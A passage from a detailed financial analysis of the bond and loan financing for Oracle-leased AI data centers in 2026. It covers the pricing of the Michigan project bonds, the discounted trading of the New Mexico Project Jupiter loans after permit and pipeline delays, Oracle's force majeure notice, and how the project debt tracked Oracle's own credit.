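PIMCO's preference for long-term debt also added to the cost, but that addition is part of the government yield, not the project premium. On April 24, the 20-year government bond yielded almost one percentage point more than the five-year bond, which yielded 3.92%.

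### The amount of AI debt on sale

When many similar borrowers need money at the same time, investors can choose among them and wait for better terms. The supply of data center debt grew fast in the months before the Michigan sale. Companies sold $26.6 billion of junk bonds for AI infrastructure in the United States in the first four months of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*.

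Debt for a Nevada project that Nvidia was expected to lease shows how quickly yields rose. The developers borrowed $3.8 billion at 5.9% in February. On April 28, four days after the Michigan sale, they sold another $4.59 billion of bonds at 6.74%, Treasury & Risk reported. The 0.84-percentage-point increase had no direct connection with Oracle's credit. Some of it may reflect the project's larger debt or higher government yields. Reports that OpenAI had missed its sales targets also unsettled the market on the day of the second sale.

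Heavy borrowing affected Oracle's own bonds too. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* says Oracle's spread widened by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points between September 2025 and early February 2026, and attributes this mostly to expected new borrowing rather than the state of the business. Oracle's debt had been trading "like junk" for weeks, but it rallied after the company said it would also raise about $25 billion of equity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026).

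That rally only partly supports TwentyFour's explanation. Selling shares reduces the number of bonds Oracle has to sell, but it also strengthens Oracle's finances, so investors who doubted those finances would have welcomed the plan too. Whatever caused the rally, heavy borrowing by Oracle raises the yields on both its own bonds and the Michigan bonds. It widens the gap between them only if investors become more reluctant to buy project debt than Oracle's own bonds.

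### Would a stronger tenant have paid less?

Investors may have wanted a higher yield on the Michigan bonds because they distrusted Oracle. Bonds backed by other technology companies can help test this explanation. The closest match is the debt for Meta's planned one-gigawatt (approximately) campus in El Paso, Texas. In July 2026, a joint venture owned 80% by BlackRock, an asset manager, and 20% by Meta was selling more than $12 billion of bonds for the campus. Investors wanted yields above 7%, according to Capacity.

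| Bonds | Date | Company behind the rent | Term | Yield | Government bond yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | April 2026 | Oracle | 19.5 years | 7.62% | 4.88% (20-year) | 2.7 points |
| Storey County, Nevada (junk) | April 2026 | Nvidia, expected tenant | 5 years | 6.74% | 3.92% (5-year) | 2.8 points |
| El Paso, Texas | July 2026 | Meta | Long-term | Above 7%, as sought by investors | About 5% (20-year, early June) | More than 2 points |

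Meta has a much higher credit rating than Oracle, yet investors wanted about as much yield from the bonds for its El Paso project as from Oracle's own debt. Oracle's 2045 bonds yielded 7.2% around late June, according to BondbloX. Meta's own long bonds almost certainly yielded less than 7%, so the El Paso bonds also yielded more than the tenant's own debt. Investors were therefore not singling out Oracle in April when they wanted more yield on the Michigan bonds than on Oracle's own.

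Meta's Louisiana bonds suggest that timing also mattered. Capacity says Meta got generous terms on that $27 billion financing in October 2025 but faced markedly higher yields for El Paso nine months later, although the structure was nearly identical and Meta's credit had not deteriorated. Government yields explain a little of the change. The 20-year yield averaged 4.61% in October 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed, and was 5.03% on June 5, 2026. The rest presumably came from the amount of AI debt on sale and investors' greater caution about such projects. The Michigan bonds came onto the market between the two Meta deals, so comparing them only with the Louisiana bonds would wrongly attribute some of the general increase to Oracle.

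The promises behind the bonds also differ. Meta owns part of the El Paso venture, and in Louisiana it has promised to compensate investors, which helps make up for a short first lease period. The Michigan lease doesn't need such a promise, and if Oracle's credit were as good as Meta's, it would arguably be safer for a lender than the Louisiana lease.

With Oracle as the tenant, the Michigan bonds still had to offer a higher yield than bonds for a similar project with a stronger tenant. Their spread over government bonds was up to 0.7 percentage points wider than the spread investors sought in El Paso. The gap would probably have been larger if both deals had been priced on the same day, because the market for AI project debt seems to have worsened between April and July. But "above 7%" for El Paso could mean 7.1% or 7.5%, and a higher figure would narrow the gap.

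Demand for other bonds supports the same conclusion. In April, a venture called Meridian sold $5.7 billion of junk bonds for two data centers in Indiana, and investors placed orders for more than three times that amount, according to White & Case. Google had promised to pay the rent if the tenant, a start-up called Fluidstack, did not. The Michigan bonds had an investment-grade rating but were reported only as covered, meaning that orders at least matched the amount on sale. The Michigan sale was also more than twice as large, which makes it harder to attract orders for several times the amount.

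KBRA gave the QTS data centers and the Michigan campus the same project risk score, "Strong". The Michigan bonds' lower rating must therefore come largely from something else, most likely the credit of the campus's tenant, Oracle.

The evidence therefore supports the "Oracle risk" explanation of Oracle's 2.1-point spread, which a stronger tenant would have reduced, but the evidence is much weaker for the project premium. The spread and the premium are not fully separate, because a weak tenant makes some project risks matter more. Bondholders need a new tenant only if Oracle fails, so doubts about reletting add more to the yield with Oracle as the tenant than they would with Meta.

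### Who pays the higher yield?

On $14 billion of debt, the project premium comes to about $90 million to $140 million a year for as long as the project company pays only interest. The project company pays this money to the bondholders, but either its owners or Oracle could bear the cost.

If Oracle and Related Digital fixed the rent before investors set the yield, the yield premium would come out of the owners' profits. In the interest-only years, the owners would probably keep about $150 million a year after debt payments, compared with roughly $240 million to $290 million without the premium.

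Oracle would pay for the higher yield if its lease ties rent to the project's cost. Developers of single-tenant buildings often set rent as a percentage of total cost, which can include interest during construction. In that case, a higher yield raises the rent, and Oracle eventually records a larger lease liability.

Neither Oracle nor Related Digital has published the rent or the formula for it, so how they divided the cost is not public. Oracle agreed to change some lease terms shortly before the sale and could have agreed to a different rent then, but reports of those changes do not mention an increase. KBRA raised its estimate of the average debt service coverage ratio from 1.13 to 1.14 between April 24 and May 1. A change that small could come from slightly higher rent, slightly lower debt payments or rounding.

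Related Digital and Blackstone committed their equity on the day the bonds sold, when they knew what the debt would cost, so they must have considered the remaining profit acceptable. Whoever bore the extra interest cost in Michigan, Oracle will probably bear more of it in later deals, because a developer that expects to borrow at 7.6% will not offer a rent that yields enough profit only if it borrows at 6.6%.

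## What happened to the New Mexico loans when the project met delays?

The loans for Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, lost 10% to 15% of their market value by the autumn of 2026. Banks quoted them at about 90 cents on the dollar in September, and the British bank HSBC then sold some for about 85 cents. The developer had put up buildings by then, but the campus had neither the gas pipeline nor the air permit it needs to generate electricity. Oracle had also told the developer that it might start paying rent later than planned. This notice did not put the loans in default, but a long delay could leave the project company without enough money to pay interest.

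### A pipeline and less than a mile of state land

Blue Owl's Stack Infrastructure is building the 2.45-gigawatt campus on 1,400 acres. About 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion for the project. The campus is supposed to generate much of its own electricity. The developers first planned two gas-fired power plants, then switched in spring 2026 to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Either plan needs a gas pipeline and an air-quality permit.

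Energy Transfer planned to build a 17-mile gas pipeline for $60 million and finish it by August 2026. Only 0.63 miles would cross state trust land, but the State Land Office refused permission on March 20, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). The office told Energy Transfer to find another route.

Federal officials were more helpful. In May the Bureau of Land Management approved the pipeline's 16 miles on federal land after cutting its environmental review from a year to 14 days, as KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review* (2026) describes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission still had to approve the whole line, and its staff objected that the application was incomplete. Oracle urged the commission to give Energy Transfer more time to supply a missing document and then to approve the pipeline immediately.

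Energy Transfer asked the state to reconsider, but land commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused again on July 14. She wrote that the pipeline would help the project's investors without significantly benefiting state land, and that the fuel cells would still pollute heavily, according to Bowling's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026). By September the expected completion date had slipped to February 1, 2027, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026).

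### The air permit

The project has faced local opposition since at least September 19, 2025, when county commissioners approved $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for it. In New Mexico, such bonds mainly reduce a project's property tax, and the company that benefits usually buys them itself, so outside investors have not lent the $165 billion. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center sued the county, alleging that the commissioners' meeting broke the state's open meetings law, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026).

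Opponents also challenged the air permit. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports that the campus would emit a projected 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as Albuquerque, the state's largest city. *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state environment department moved a public hearing from October 19 up to September 14, and that environmental lawyers worried the process was rushed.

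That hearing did not happen on time. In August the state Supreme Court paused the permit proceedings, and the hearing officer withdrew after environmental groups sought to disqualify him, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*. Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the company building the power system, asked the court to lift the pause temporarily, but the judges unanimously refused, Salas (2026) reported on September 1 in *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers*. About two weeks later the court rejected two challenges to the project and let the permit process resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026).

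In mid-October Oracle and Yucca proposed capping the fuel cells' output, which they said would cut permitted emissions by about 35% without reducing the planned computing capacity. The state had to decide on the permit by November 23, but it had scheduled the new hearing for December 7. In November Yucca waived its right to a decision by the deadline. If it hadn't, the state might have refused the permit, which could have forced Yucca to start again, according to Ashraf in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*.

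Willis reported in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that Yucca and the state also asked to postpone the hearing without immediately setting a new date. Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that this was the first time the developers had sought to delay the permit, and that the finished buildings still had no power.

Stack does not need the air permit to build the data center buildings, so that work has continued. The progress is good for the lenders, but the project company keeps adding to its debt without knowing when the site will have electricity.

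### What buyers would pay for the loans

On September 18, before Oracle's notice became public, CNA reported that Santander and Jefferies were among the banks quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. The wider sale had stalled, so the banks were holding more of the debt than they had planned.

Shortly after Oracle sent the notice, HSBC sold about $300 million of its loans for around 85 cents on the dollar, The Straits Times reported in November. At exactly 85 cents, the bank would have received $255 million and lost $45 million before fees. An upfront fee of 1%, or $3 million, would have reduced the loss to $42 million.

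The loss would be about the same if the project company had not yet drawn all of the $300 million. The buyer of a partly drawn loan normally has to lend the rest at full price later, so the seller compensates the buyer for the discount on that part too.

The table shows what different prices would mean for $300 million of fully drawn loans. It assumes the terms the banks were discussing in 2025, with interest of about 6.5% and repayment in late 2029, or in late 2031 if the borrower uses both extensions.

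| Price per dollar | Seller's loss before fees | Buyer's yearly return if repaid in three years | Buyer's yearly return if repaid in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 cents | $27 million | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| 89 cents | $33 million | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| 85 cents | $45 million | 12.8% | 10.5% |

The low margin on the original loans explains only part of the discount. A buyer who wanted a margin of 4.5 percentage points, the highest that TD Cowen reported for newer Oracle-related projects, would have paid about 92 to 95 cents on the dollar for the New Mexico loans. The other 7 to 10 cents of HSBC's discount must have had other causes, such as Oracle's downgrade in July, the permit delays or HSBC's wish to sell quickly.

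Rising interest rates are a less likely explanation. They lower the price of fixed-rate bonds, but the interest on these loans moves with short-term rates. Higher rates can still hurt the lenders indirectly, because the project company needs more cash to pay interest.

### Why these loans rarely trade

Banks usually keep a construction loan on their books until the borrower repays it. A buyer of such a loan has to understand the state of the building work, the permits and the lease, much of which is private, and may have to provide more money as construction continues. The New Mexico debt is split into several tranches tied to different buildings, so the price of one tranche may not apply to another.

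Banks that arrange a loan together may also sign a pooled sell-down agreement. They typically agree to sell through a joint process and share the sales, so that no bank can sell first by undercutting the others. Suppose four banks each want to sell $1 billion of a loan and an investor offers to buy $400 million. Under an equal split, each bank would sell $100 million. If one bank instead sold its whole $1 billion at 90 cents on the dollar, the other three would find it hard to get 98 cents.

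Such an agreement can prevent a bank from selling on its own, even at a loss, until the agreement expires. HSBC must have been free to sell when it made its deal, but it's not publicly known whether it had signed such an agreement or whether other lenders were still bound by one. A lack of sales is therefore weak evidence that the other banks are confident in the project.

HSBC's $300 million was less than 2% of the $18 billion. At HSBC's price, the loss on the full amount would be $2.7 billion, but banks that keep their loans may still be repaid in full. They generally don't have to record a fall in the market price of a loan they intend to hold, though they must set money aside for losses they expect from default. Banks that still plan to sell usually have to record the lower price.

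### Oracle's notice

Oracle's force majeure notice became public on September 24, 2026. It could let Oracle put off rent for three years from the date the rent falls due, but only if Oracle and the Blue Owl unit agree that a force majeure event has affected the site's power, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. The notice does not cancel the lease, and Oracle would still pay other costs during the delay and owe rent for the full lease term afterwards.

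Oracle said that such notices are common in large developments and do not by themselves show a delay. That is plausible, because contracts often require prompt notice from a company that may later claim relief. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that the investment bank RBC Capital Markets thought Oracle's own view of the risk had changed enough for it to want legal protection. Oracle and RBC can both be right, since Oracle could expect to open on time and still think a delay likely enough to prepare for.

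Oracle said the project "remains on our planned schedule", but a person familiar with the deal told Reuters that it was running a year late because of problems securing power (*Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing*). In June, Oracle had expected to deliver the first computing capacity in the first half of 2027. Reports about the notice gave 2028 as the planned opening. Oracle's June forecast may have covered only the first buildings and its September statement the whole campus, or Oracle may have adopted a later schedule and been on time by that one. A one-year delay would move the first delivery to the first half of 2028, which fits the second explanation.

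Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said on September 10 that the project would not affect the company's forecasts for fiscal 2027. His statement is weak evidence of whether the site is late, because that fiscal year ends in May 2027 and even a campus that opened on the June schedule would have contributed only a few months of revenue.

### How the lease compares with Michigan's

*$ORCL's New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms* (Mark, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's account of the lease. A hell-or-high-water clause requires a tenant to keep paying whatever happens to the property. According to this summary, Oracle is responsible for securing power, cannot terminate the lease and must pay rent whether or not the site has electricity.

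This can be consistent with the reported right to defer rent for three years, because a lease can generally forbid the tenant to cancel or withhold rent but allow late payment for a reason named in the contract. If both reports are accurate, Oracle could wait up to three years and would then have to pay even if the campus still had no power.

Oracle's responsibility for power may also explain why it sent the notice. If the landlord only has to provide finished buildings, Oracle could owe rent on buildings it can't use while it waits for a pipeline and a permit.

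| Lease term | Michigan | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Start of rent | A fixed date, even if a building is late | Date not public; Oracle may be able to defer rent for three years |
| Right to terminate | None for late delivery | Reportedly none |
| Source of power | DTE Energy, under contracts with Oracle | Mainly fuel cells on the site; reportedly Oracle's responsibility |
| Force majeure | Not public | Reportedly covers power problems, if both sides agree |
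| Main evidence | KBRA's description of the leases | Press reports based mostly on unnamed people |

The fixed start date in Michigan protects bondholders from late construction better than the New Mexico lenders appear to be protected from late power. Michigan's force majeure terms are not public, so the contracts may differ less than they appear to in the table. But Michigan's bondholders have less reason to worry about power, because a regulated utility will supply their campus.

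Several important terms of the New Mexico lease are not public, including the rent, the date it starts and the events that count as force majeure. It's also unclear who would settle the dispute if Oracle claimed a deferral and the landlord disagreed. Permit refusals are outside Oracle's control in one sense, but the landlord could argue that a company that took responsibility for power also accepted the risk of not getting permits.

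### What late rent would do to the project company

Once the project company has drawn all $18 billion, interest at 6.5% will be

$18 billion × 0.065 ≈ $1.17 billion a year,

or about $98 million a month. A construction budget normally includes enough money to pay interest until the planned start of rent. If the rent started a year late, the project company would need about another $1.17 billion. Over three years it would need $3.5 billion, or $3.7 billion if it borrowed the interest and paid interest on that too.

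Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, according to Reuters. A one-year delay would cost the equivalent of about 40% of that equity, and a three-year delay more than all of it. Blue Owl would also wait longer for the higher returns it earns once the campus is complete.

These estimates could be much too high if the "other interim costs" that Oracle would still pay include interest on the loans. In that case, the project company could make its payments during a deferral, and its owners would lose the most. Free Press Journal does not specify what the costs cover.

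Even with its interest paid, the project company might have trouble refinancing the loans on time. If rent started in 2031 instead of 2028, the loans would be at or near their final due date, even with both extensions. The project company would then have to find new lenders for $18 billion when its tenant had just begun paying rent.

The lenders could lose money even before a missed payment, as HSBC's sale shows. The notice did not trigger a default on the loans, according to Free Press Journal, but it gave buyers reason to expect later repayment and more uncertainty, and so to offer a lower price.

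### Why Oracle's bondholders might welcome a delay

If the New Mexico campus has no power, Oracle earns nothing from OpenAI there, and any rent it pays leaves less cash for its other debts, including its bonds. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company would not want to pay rent on a project that does not yet exist and brings in no money. Peck concluded that Oracle's ability to put off payments should give its bondholders some comfort.

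The project lenders have the opposite interest. During a delay, Oracle keeps rent that the project company could otherwise use to pay interest on its loans. Oracle would still pay rent for the same number of years, but later payments are worth less. At a discount rate of 6.5%, postponing every payment by three years reduces the present value of the rent by about 17%. For rent worth $20 billion today, Oracle would gain about $3.4 billion at the landlord's expense.

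Oracle's bondholders would still be better off if the campus opened on time, because deferring rent only reduces the harm from losing OpenAI's payments. The price of insurance against an Oracle default rose to a record after news of the notice, which suggests that the signs of trouble worried investors more than the possible savings reassured them.

Some investors, including banks, may have lent to both Oracle and the New Mexico project. They might prefer Oracle to keep its cash or to pay the rent, depending on which loan is larger and which borrower is weaker. Oracle also has a reason not to press its landlords too hard, because it will need more buildings. Lenders that lose money in New Mexico are likely to insist on a fixed rent date for those buildings, as lenders did in Michigan, or charge more to do without one. According to Reuters, the notice was already affecting financing talks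 for other projects in September, including a campus that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Ohio.

### Permits, talks and prices in December 2026

By early December, Oracle and Blue Owl had not announced that they agreed a force majeure event had occurred, so Oracle had not publicly secured a deferral. Both companies had said in September that they remained committed to the project. The most recent price reported for the loans was still in the mid-80s, from HSBC's sale. The $25 million piece in the November loan auction could provide another price, but the result was not public.

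The state had not granted the air permit and the hearing had no new date, so a decision before 2027 was unlikely. Yucca cannot build the power system without the permit, so finishing the pipeline in February would not be enough to start the computers.

Politics had also become less favorable to the project. Governor-elect Deb Haaland promised that on her first day in office she would order a pause on new large data centers. Some lawmakers wanted an 18-month pause, and state representative Nathan Small, an early supporter of Project Jupiter, now backed a moratorium, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). A pause on new projects might not affect a campus already under construction, but state senator Carrie Hamblen described a moratorium as one way to try to stop Project Jupiter.

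A separate bill could matter more to the lenders because its sponsors may apply it to existing data centers. It would require large sites to use clean energy, pay their own energy costs and disclose their water use. A strict clean energy rule would be a serious problem for a campus that depends on gas. The sponsors had not yet written the bill's text, and one of them, Kristina Ortez, said writing the detailed rules could take 18 to 24 months. If lawmakers passed the bill in early 2027, the project company might not know the final rules until late 2028 or 2029, shortly before it had to repay or extend the loans.

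## Has the project debt moved with Oracle's own bonds since April 2026?

The project debt has probably moved with Oracle's own bonds since April 2026, but public prices are too scarce to show how closely. Bonds for Oracle-leased sites and Oracle's own bonds fell together on the two days for which news reports cover both. No news report appears to have given a price for the Michigan bonds since late April 2026. If their extra yield over Oracle's bonds was the same in early November as at their sale, they were worth about 87 cents on the dollar then.

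### What price movements could show

If investors treat project debt as another form of Oracle debt, bad news about Oracle or OpenAI should lower the price of the debt on every Oracle-leased site. If they judge each project separately, the price of the Michigan bonds should move with news about the Michigan campus and change little after a delay in New Mexico.

Some investors count a company's own bonds and the debt of its data center vehicles toward the same exposure limit. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said that some institutions were close to their limits for a single company as a result, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). An investor at its limit for Oracle might sell either Oracle's own bonds or the Michigan bonds, so the prices of both could fall even if nothing had changed at the campus.

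Price movements are hard to interpret because trouble at a site also hurts Oracle. In early October, Morgan Stanley's credit analysts saw a material risk that the Wisconsin campus would lack meaningful power until mid-2028, although Oracle had expected to deliver computing there in the second half of 2027. The buildings were under construction, but the new transmission lines still needed state approval. Lindsay Tyler, one of the analysts, said the delay would also postpone Oracle's revenue and cash flow, according to Freedom Bunker's *Delayed Revenue, Delayed Cash Flow* (2026). Oracle's shares fell as much as 6% on October 8 after a report that it might truck gas to the New Mexico campus. Bad news about one site can therefore lower the value of Oracle's debt, and a weaker Oracle can lower the value of the debt on its other sites.

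Hedging also connects the two markets, because some project lenders probably insure themselves against an Oracle default. In November 2025, Morgan Stanley thought banks might drop some of these hedges after selling their loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025).

### Five events in 2026

| Date | News | Oracle's debt | Michigan bonds | Other data center debt |
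|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 | OpenAI had missed internal targets for users and sales | Spreads widened at all maturities | Spread widened slightly | Notes from CoreWeave and Edged Compute fell to record lows |
| July 9 | S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- | Default insurance reached a record 2.03 points a year by July 21 | No reported price | Investors sought more than 7% on Meta's El Paso bonds that month |
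| September 24 | Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico became public | Bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents | Probably fell, then partly recovered | The notice affected talks on financing other projects |
| November 2 | Oracle sold $10 billion of notes | New notes due in 2046 yielded 8.67% | No reported price | No reported reaction |
| December 4 | OpenAI was nearly 20% short of its fourth-quarter revenue target | Yields on several bonds reached records | No reported price | No reported reaction |

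The April report came four days after the sale of the Michigan bonds. Oracle's bonds and the Michigan bonds both weakened, but some junk-rated debt fell further. Edged Compute, a data center company, had sold five-year bonds at full price a week earlier, and they fell more than a cent that day to 97.25 cents on the dollar, according to Treasury & Risk. A one-cent fall adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the yield of a five-year bond. The Michigan spread widened only "marginally", so doubts about OpenAI did not have an especially large effect on the Michigan bonds.

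Oracle's bonds then recovered. On May 19 its bonds due in November 2029 yielded 0.95 percentage points more than government bonds, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Credit Outperforms as Tech Bond Spreads Diverge* (2026). That gap had narrowed sharply over three months compared with the gaps for other technology companies' bonds. No comparable report covers the Michigan bonds, so it is unclear whether they recovered too.

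S&P's downgrade of Oracle in July was news about the company rather than a particular site. But even if the Michigan bonds fell that month, the fall would not show that investors were reacting to the downgrade, because bonds from other AI borrowers were falling at the same time and long-dated government bonds had also fallen. SpaceX sold bonds due in 2046 for 99.9 cents on the dollar on June 23, and by July 21 buyers were offering about 91 cents, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) reported that by late July, 78 of 91 bonds that large technology companies had issued in 2026 were trading at higher yields than at their sale.

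The New Mexico notice in September is better evidence. Spreads jumped that morning on bonds for sites where Oracle would be the tenant, then narrowed somewhat by the end of the day, according to Peck. She did not name the bonds, but Michigan is the only one of Oracle's five largest sites with project bonds, so its bonds were probably among them. The Michigan campus has a different developer and gets its electricity from a utility, so a missing pipeline in New Mexico could not delay it. Investors must have worried about what the notice implied for Oracle's finances, or about Oracle's willingness to postpone rent at other sites.

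The partial recovery suggests that some investors soon decided the notice mattered less for other sites. That would be reasonable for the Michigan site, where the rent starts on a fixed date.

Oracle's 2055 bonds pay fixed interest for almost 30 years, so rising interest rates lower their price far more than that of the New Mexico loans. The bonds' price of 77 cents on the dollar therefore does not mean that investors considered them riskier than the loans, which banks were quoting at about 90 cents.

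On December 4, Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded a record 8.47%, its 2036 bonds 8.91% and its 2050 bonds 8.73%, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. The cost of insurance against an Oracle default also reached a record, at about 3.85 points a year. A month earlier, Oracle had sold new 2031 notes at a yield of about 7.5% and 2046 notes at 8.67%. Its medium-term yields had therefore risen by about a percentage point, while its long-term yields had hardly changed. This suggests investors had become more worried about the next few years, when Oracle must pay for the new sites and OpenAI must start using them.

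On December 2 a New York court refused to dismiss a lawsuit over $18 billion of Oracle notes, according to AktienCheck's *Oracle Anleihen*. The investors who sued allege that Oracle failed to disclose its plans to borrow more and its dependence on OpenAI. Because the lawsuit concerns Oracle's own notes, it would affect the project companies only by weakening Oracle, their tenant.

### The comparison of 110 bonds

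Patturaja Murugaboopathy and Vidya Ranganathan of Reuters compared 110 AI-related bonds due between 2029 and 2033, using prices from the financial data company LSEG. CNA published their results on December 2, 2026, in *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The table shows how much the median spread in each group widened over three months.

| Borrower | Median increase in spread |
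|---|---|
| CoreWeave (four unsecured bonds) | 557 basis points |
| Oracle | 178 basis points |
| Data center projects | 118 basis points |
| Chipmakers | 30 basis points |
| Large cloud companies | 18 basis points |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points |

The project figure appears to include none of the debt on Oracle's five largest sites. The Michigan bonds fall due in 2045, well outside the range, and the other four sites have bank loans rather than bonds. The 118 basis points therefore show that investors became more cautious about data center projects in general, but not how much the Michigan bonds fell.

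Reuters gave figures for two of the projects but did not publish a full list. Spreads widened by 61 basis points on bonds from Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data center to Amazon, and by 290 basis points on bonds for Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave leases.

The tenant's credit probably explains much of this difference, since investors trust Amazon far more than CoreWeave. But neither project's bonds moved by the same amount as the tenant's debt. The Black Pearl spread widened about four times as much as the median for Amazon and the three other strongest cloud companies. The Helios spread widened about half as much as the median for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

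Investors may have seen construction and resale as the main risks at Black Pearl, because Amazon is very likely to pay its rent. At Helios, the tenant, CoreWeave, was the larger worry, but the campus would still have some value if CoreWeave failed. Two projects are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that project bonds can fall more than a strong tenant's debt and less than a weak tenant's.

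A delay can also hurt a project without any change in its tenant's credit. In late November, S&P lowered its rating on Edged Compute's secured bonds from BB+ to BB because delays to power transmission had pushed the opening of its Chicago data center into 2028.

### Oracle's November notes and the price of the Michigan bonds

Oracle sold its $10 billion of notes at much wider spreads than in February, according to AktienCheck's *Oracle Anleihe* (2026). Investors had initially heard that the spread on the longest notes would be about a quarter of a percentage point wider than the final spread.

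| Due | Amount | Coupon | Spread in November | Spread at the February sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.00 billion | 7.00% | 240 basis points | 95 basis points |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.45% | 275 basis points | 115 basis points |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.85% | 305 basis points | 130 basis points |
| 2037 | $2.50 billion | 8.00% | 310 basis points | Not reported |
| 2046 | $1.50 billion | 8.65% | 335 basis points | 170 basis points |

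The 8.65% coupon on the 2046 notes is higher than the 7.5% coupon on the Michigan bonds, which fall due at about the same time. But the Michigan coupon dates from April, so the difference does not show that investors came to see Oracle's own debt as riskier than the project's. Comparing the two risks would require the yield on the Michigan bonds in November.

At the April sale, the Michigan bonds yielded about 0.64 percentage points more than Oracle's own 2045 bonds. If that premium had stayed the same, the Michigan bonds would have yielded about 9.3% in November. If they still yielded 7.6%, investors would have been accepting a percentage point less than Oracle was offering on new notes. That is unlikely, because the Michigan bonds depend on Oracle's rent and are harder to sell than Oracle's own.

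The yield on Oracle's long-term debt had risen since April because the yield on 20-year government bonds rose by about 0.44 percentage points, from 4.88% to 5.32%, and Oracle's spread widened by about 1.25 points. The rise in government yields affects all long-term bonds, so the price of the Michigan bonds depends mainly on how much of the widening in Oracle's spread carried over to them.

The next table gives estimates for early November. It assumes six interest-only years after the sale, followed by equal payments until late 2045.

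| Change in the Michigan spread since April | Yield | Price per dollar | Yield compared with Oracle's 2046 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 8.1% | 95 cents | 0.6 points lower |
| Half as much as Oracle's | About 8.7% | 91 cents | About the same |
| As much as Oracle's | About 9.3% | 87 cents | 0.6 points higher |

At 87 cents on the dollar, investors would have lost about $1.7 billion on the $14 billion of bonds since the sale, including about $1.2 billion for PIMCO. Investors would recover these losses if they held the bonds until 2045 and the project company paid in full.

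The middle estimate assumes that the Michigan bonds moved relative to Oracle's in the same way that the Helios bonds moved relative to CoreWeave's. Oracle's credit is much stronger than CoreWeave's, so the Michigan bonds may have followed Oracle's more closely. But the builder had made progress since April, which should have reduced the part of the premium that compensates investors for construction risk.

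There is little reason to expect the Michigan debt to carry a fixed premium over Oracle's bonds, because a higher chance of an Oracle default affects the two groups of bondholders differently. In a hypothetical example, that chance rises from 1.5% to 5% a year, while the chance that the project fails for another reason stays at 0.5%. Oracle's bondholders would lose 60% of their money in a default, and Michigan investors would lose half of theirs if the project failed for another reason. If Michigan investors would lose 70% after an Oracle default because nobody else wanted the campus, the extra yield they needed over Oracle's bonds to cover expected losses would rise from 0.4 to 0.75 percentage points. If they would lose only 40% because another company took over the site, they could accept a yield 0.75 points below that of Oracle's bonds once the chance of default reached 5%.

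The premium on the Michigan bonds could therefore have grown, shrunk or disappeared since April. John Han, a portfolio manager at F/m Investments, told Reuters he would expect projects with stronger protections to trade at lower spreads. The fixed rent date and Oracle's guarantee should help the Michigan bonds, but the guarantee is worth less as Oracle's credit weakens.

### What does "fully funded" cover?

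Oracle said on November 20 that it had all the funding for its OpenAI contract and called itself "the first hyperscaler fully funded for this investment cycle", according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

The statement covers Oracle's own spending plan, which is mostly for equipment rather than the developers' buildings. Oracle had capped its additional capital-markets fundraising for fiscal 2027 to 2030 at $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt, and it completed both sales in early November. That was in addition to the $20 billion of shares it had sold by the end of August. Infobae explained that the plan also relies on supplier financing, equipment provided by customers and customer prepayments.

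Oracle can be fully funded without having the whole cost in cash, and it may still take on further obligations. With vendor financing, a supplier lets Oracle pay for equipment later or helps it borrow the money, so Oracle still has to pay. Oracle said this financing was in place and that further talks with vendors were only "additional options", according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Morgan Stanley remained skeptical, pointing to the vendor financing and Oracle's growing lease commitments. The cost of insurance against an Oracle default reached another record on November 25, five days after Oracle's statement.

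The plan also assumes that Oracle will generate much more cash, with a target of more than $30 billion of free cash flow, after capital spending, in fiscal 2029. If OpenAI paid late or used less computing than expected, Oracle could miss that target even if it completed its planned fundraising. That risk helps explain why the report on OpenAI's revenue hurt Oracle's bonds only two weeks after the statement.

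Oracle's funding does not repay the developers' construction loans. The project companies for the two Vantage campuses and the New Mexico site will have to refinance $56 billion by about late 2031. The Michigan project company avoided this by selling long-term bonds.

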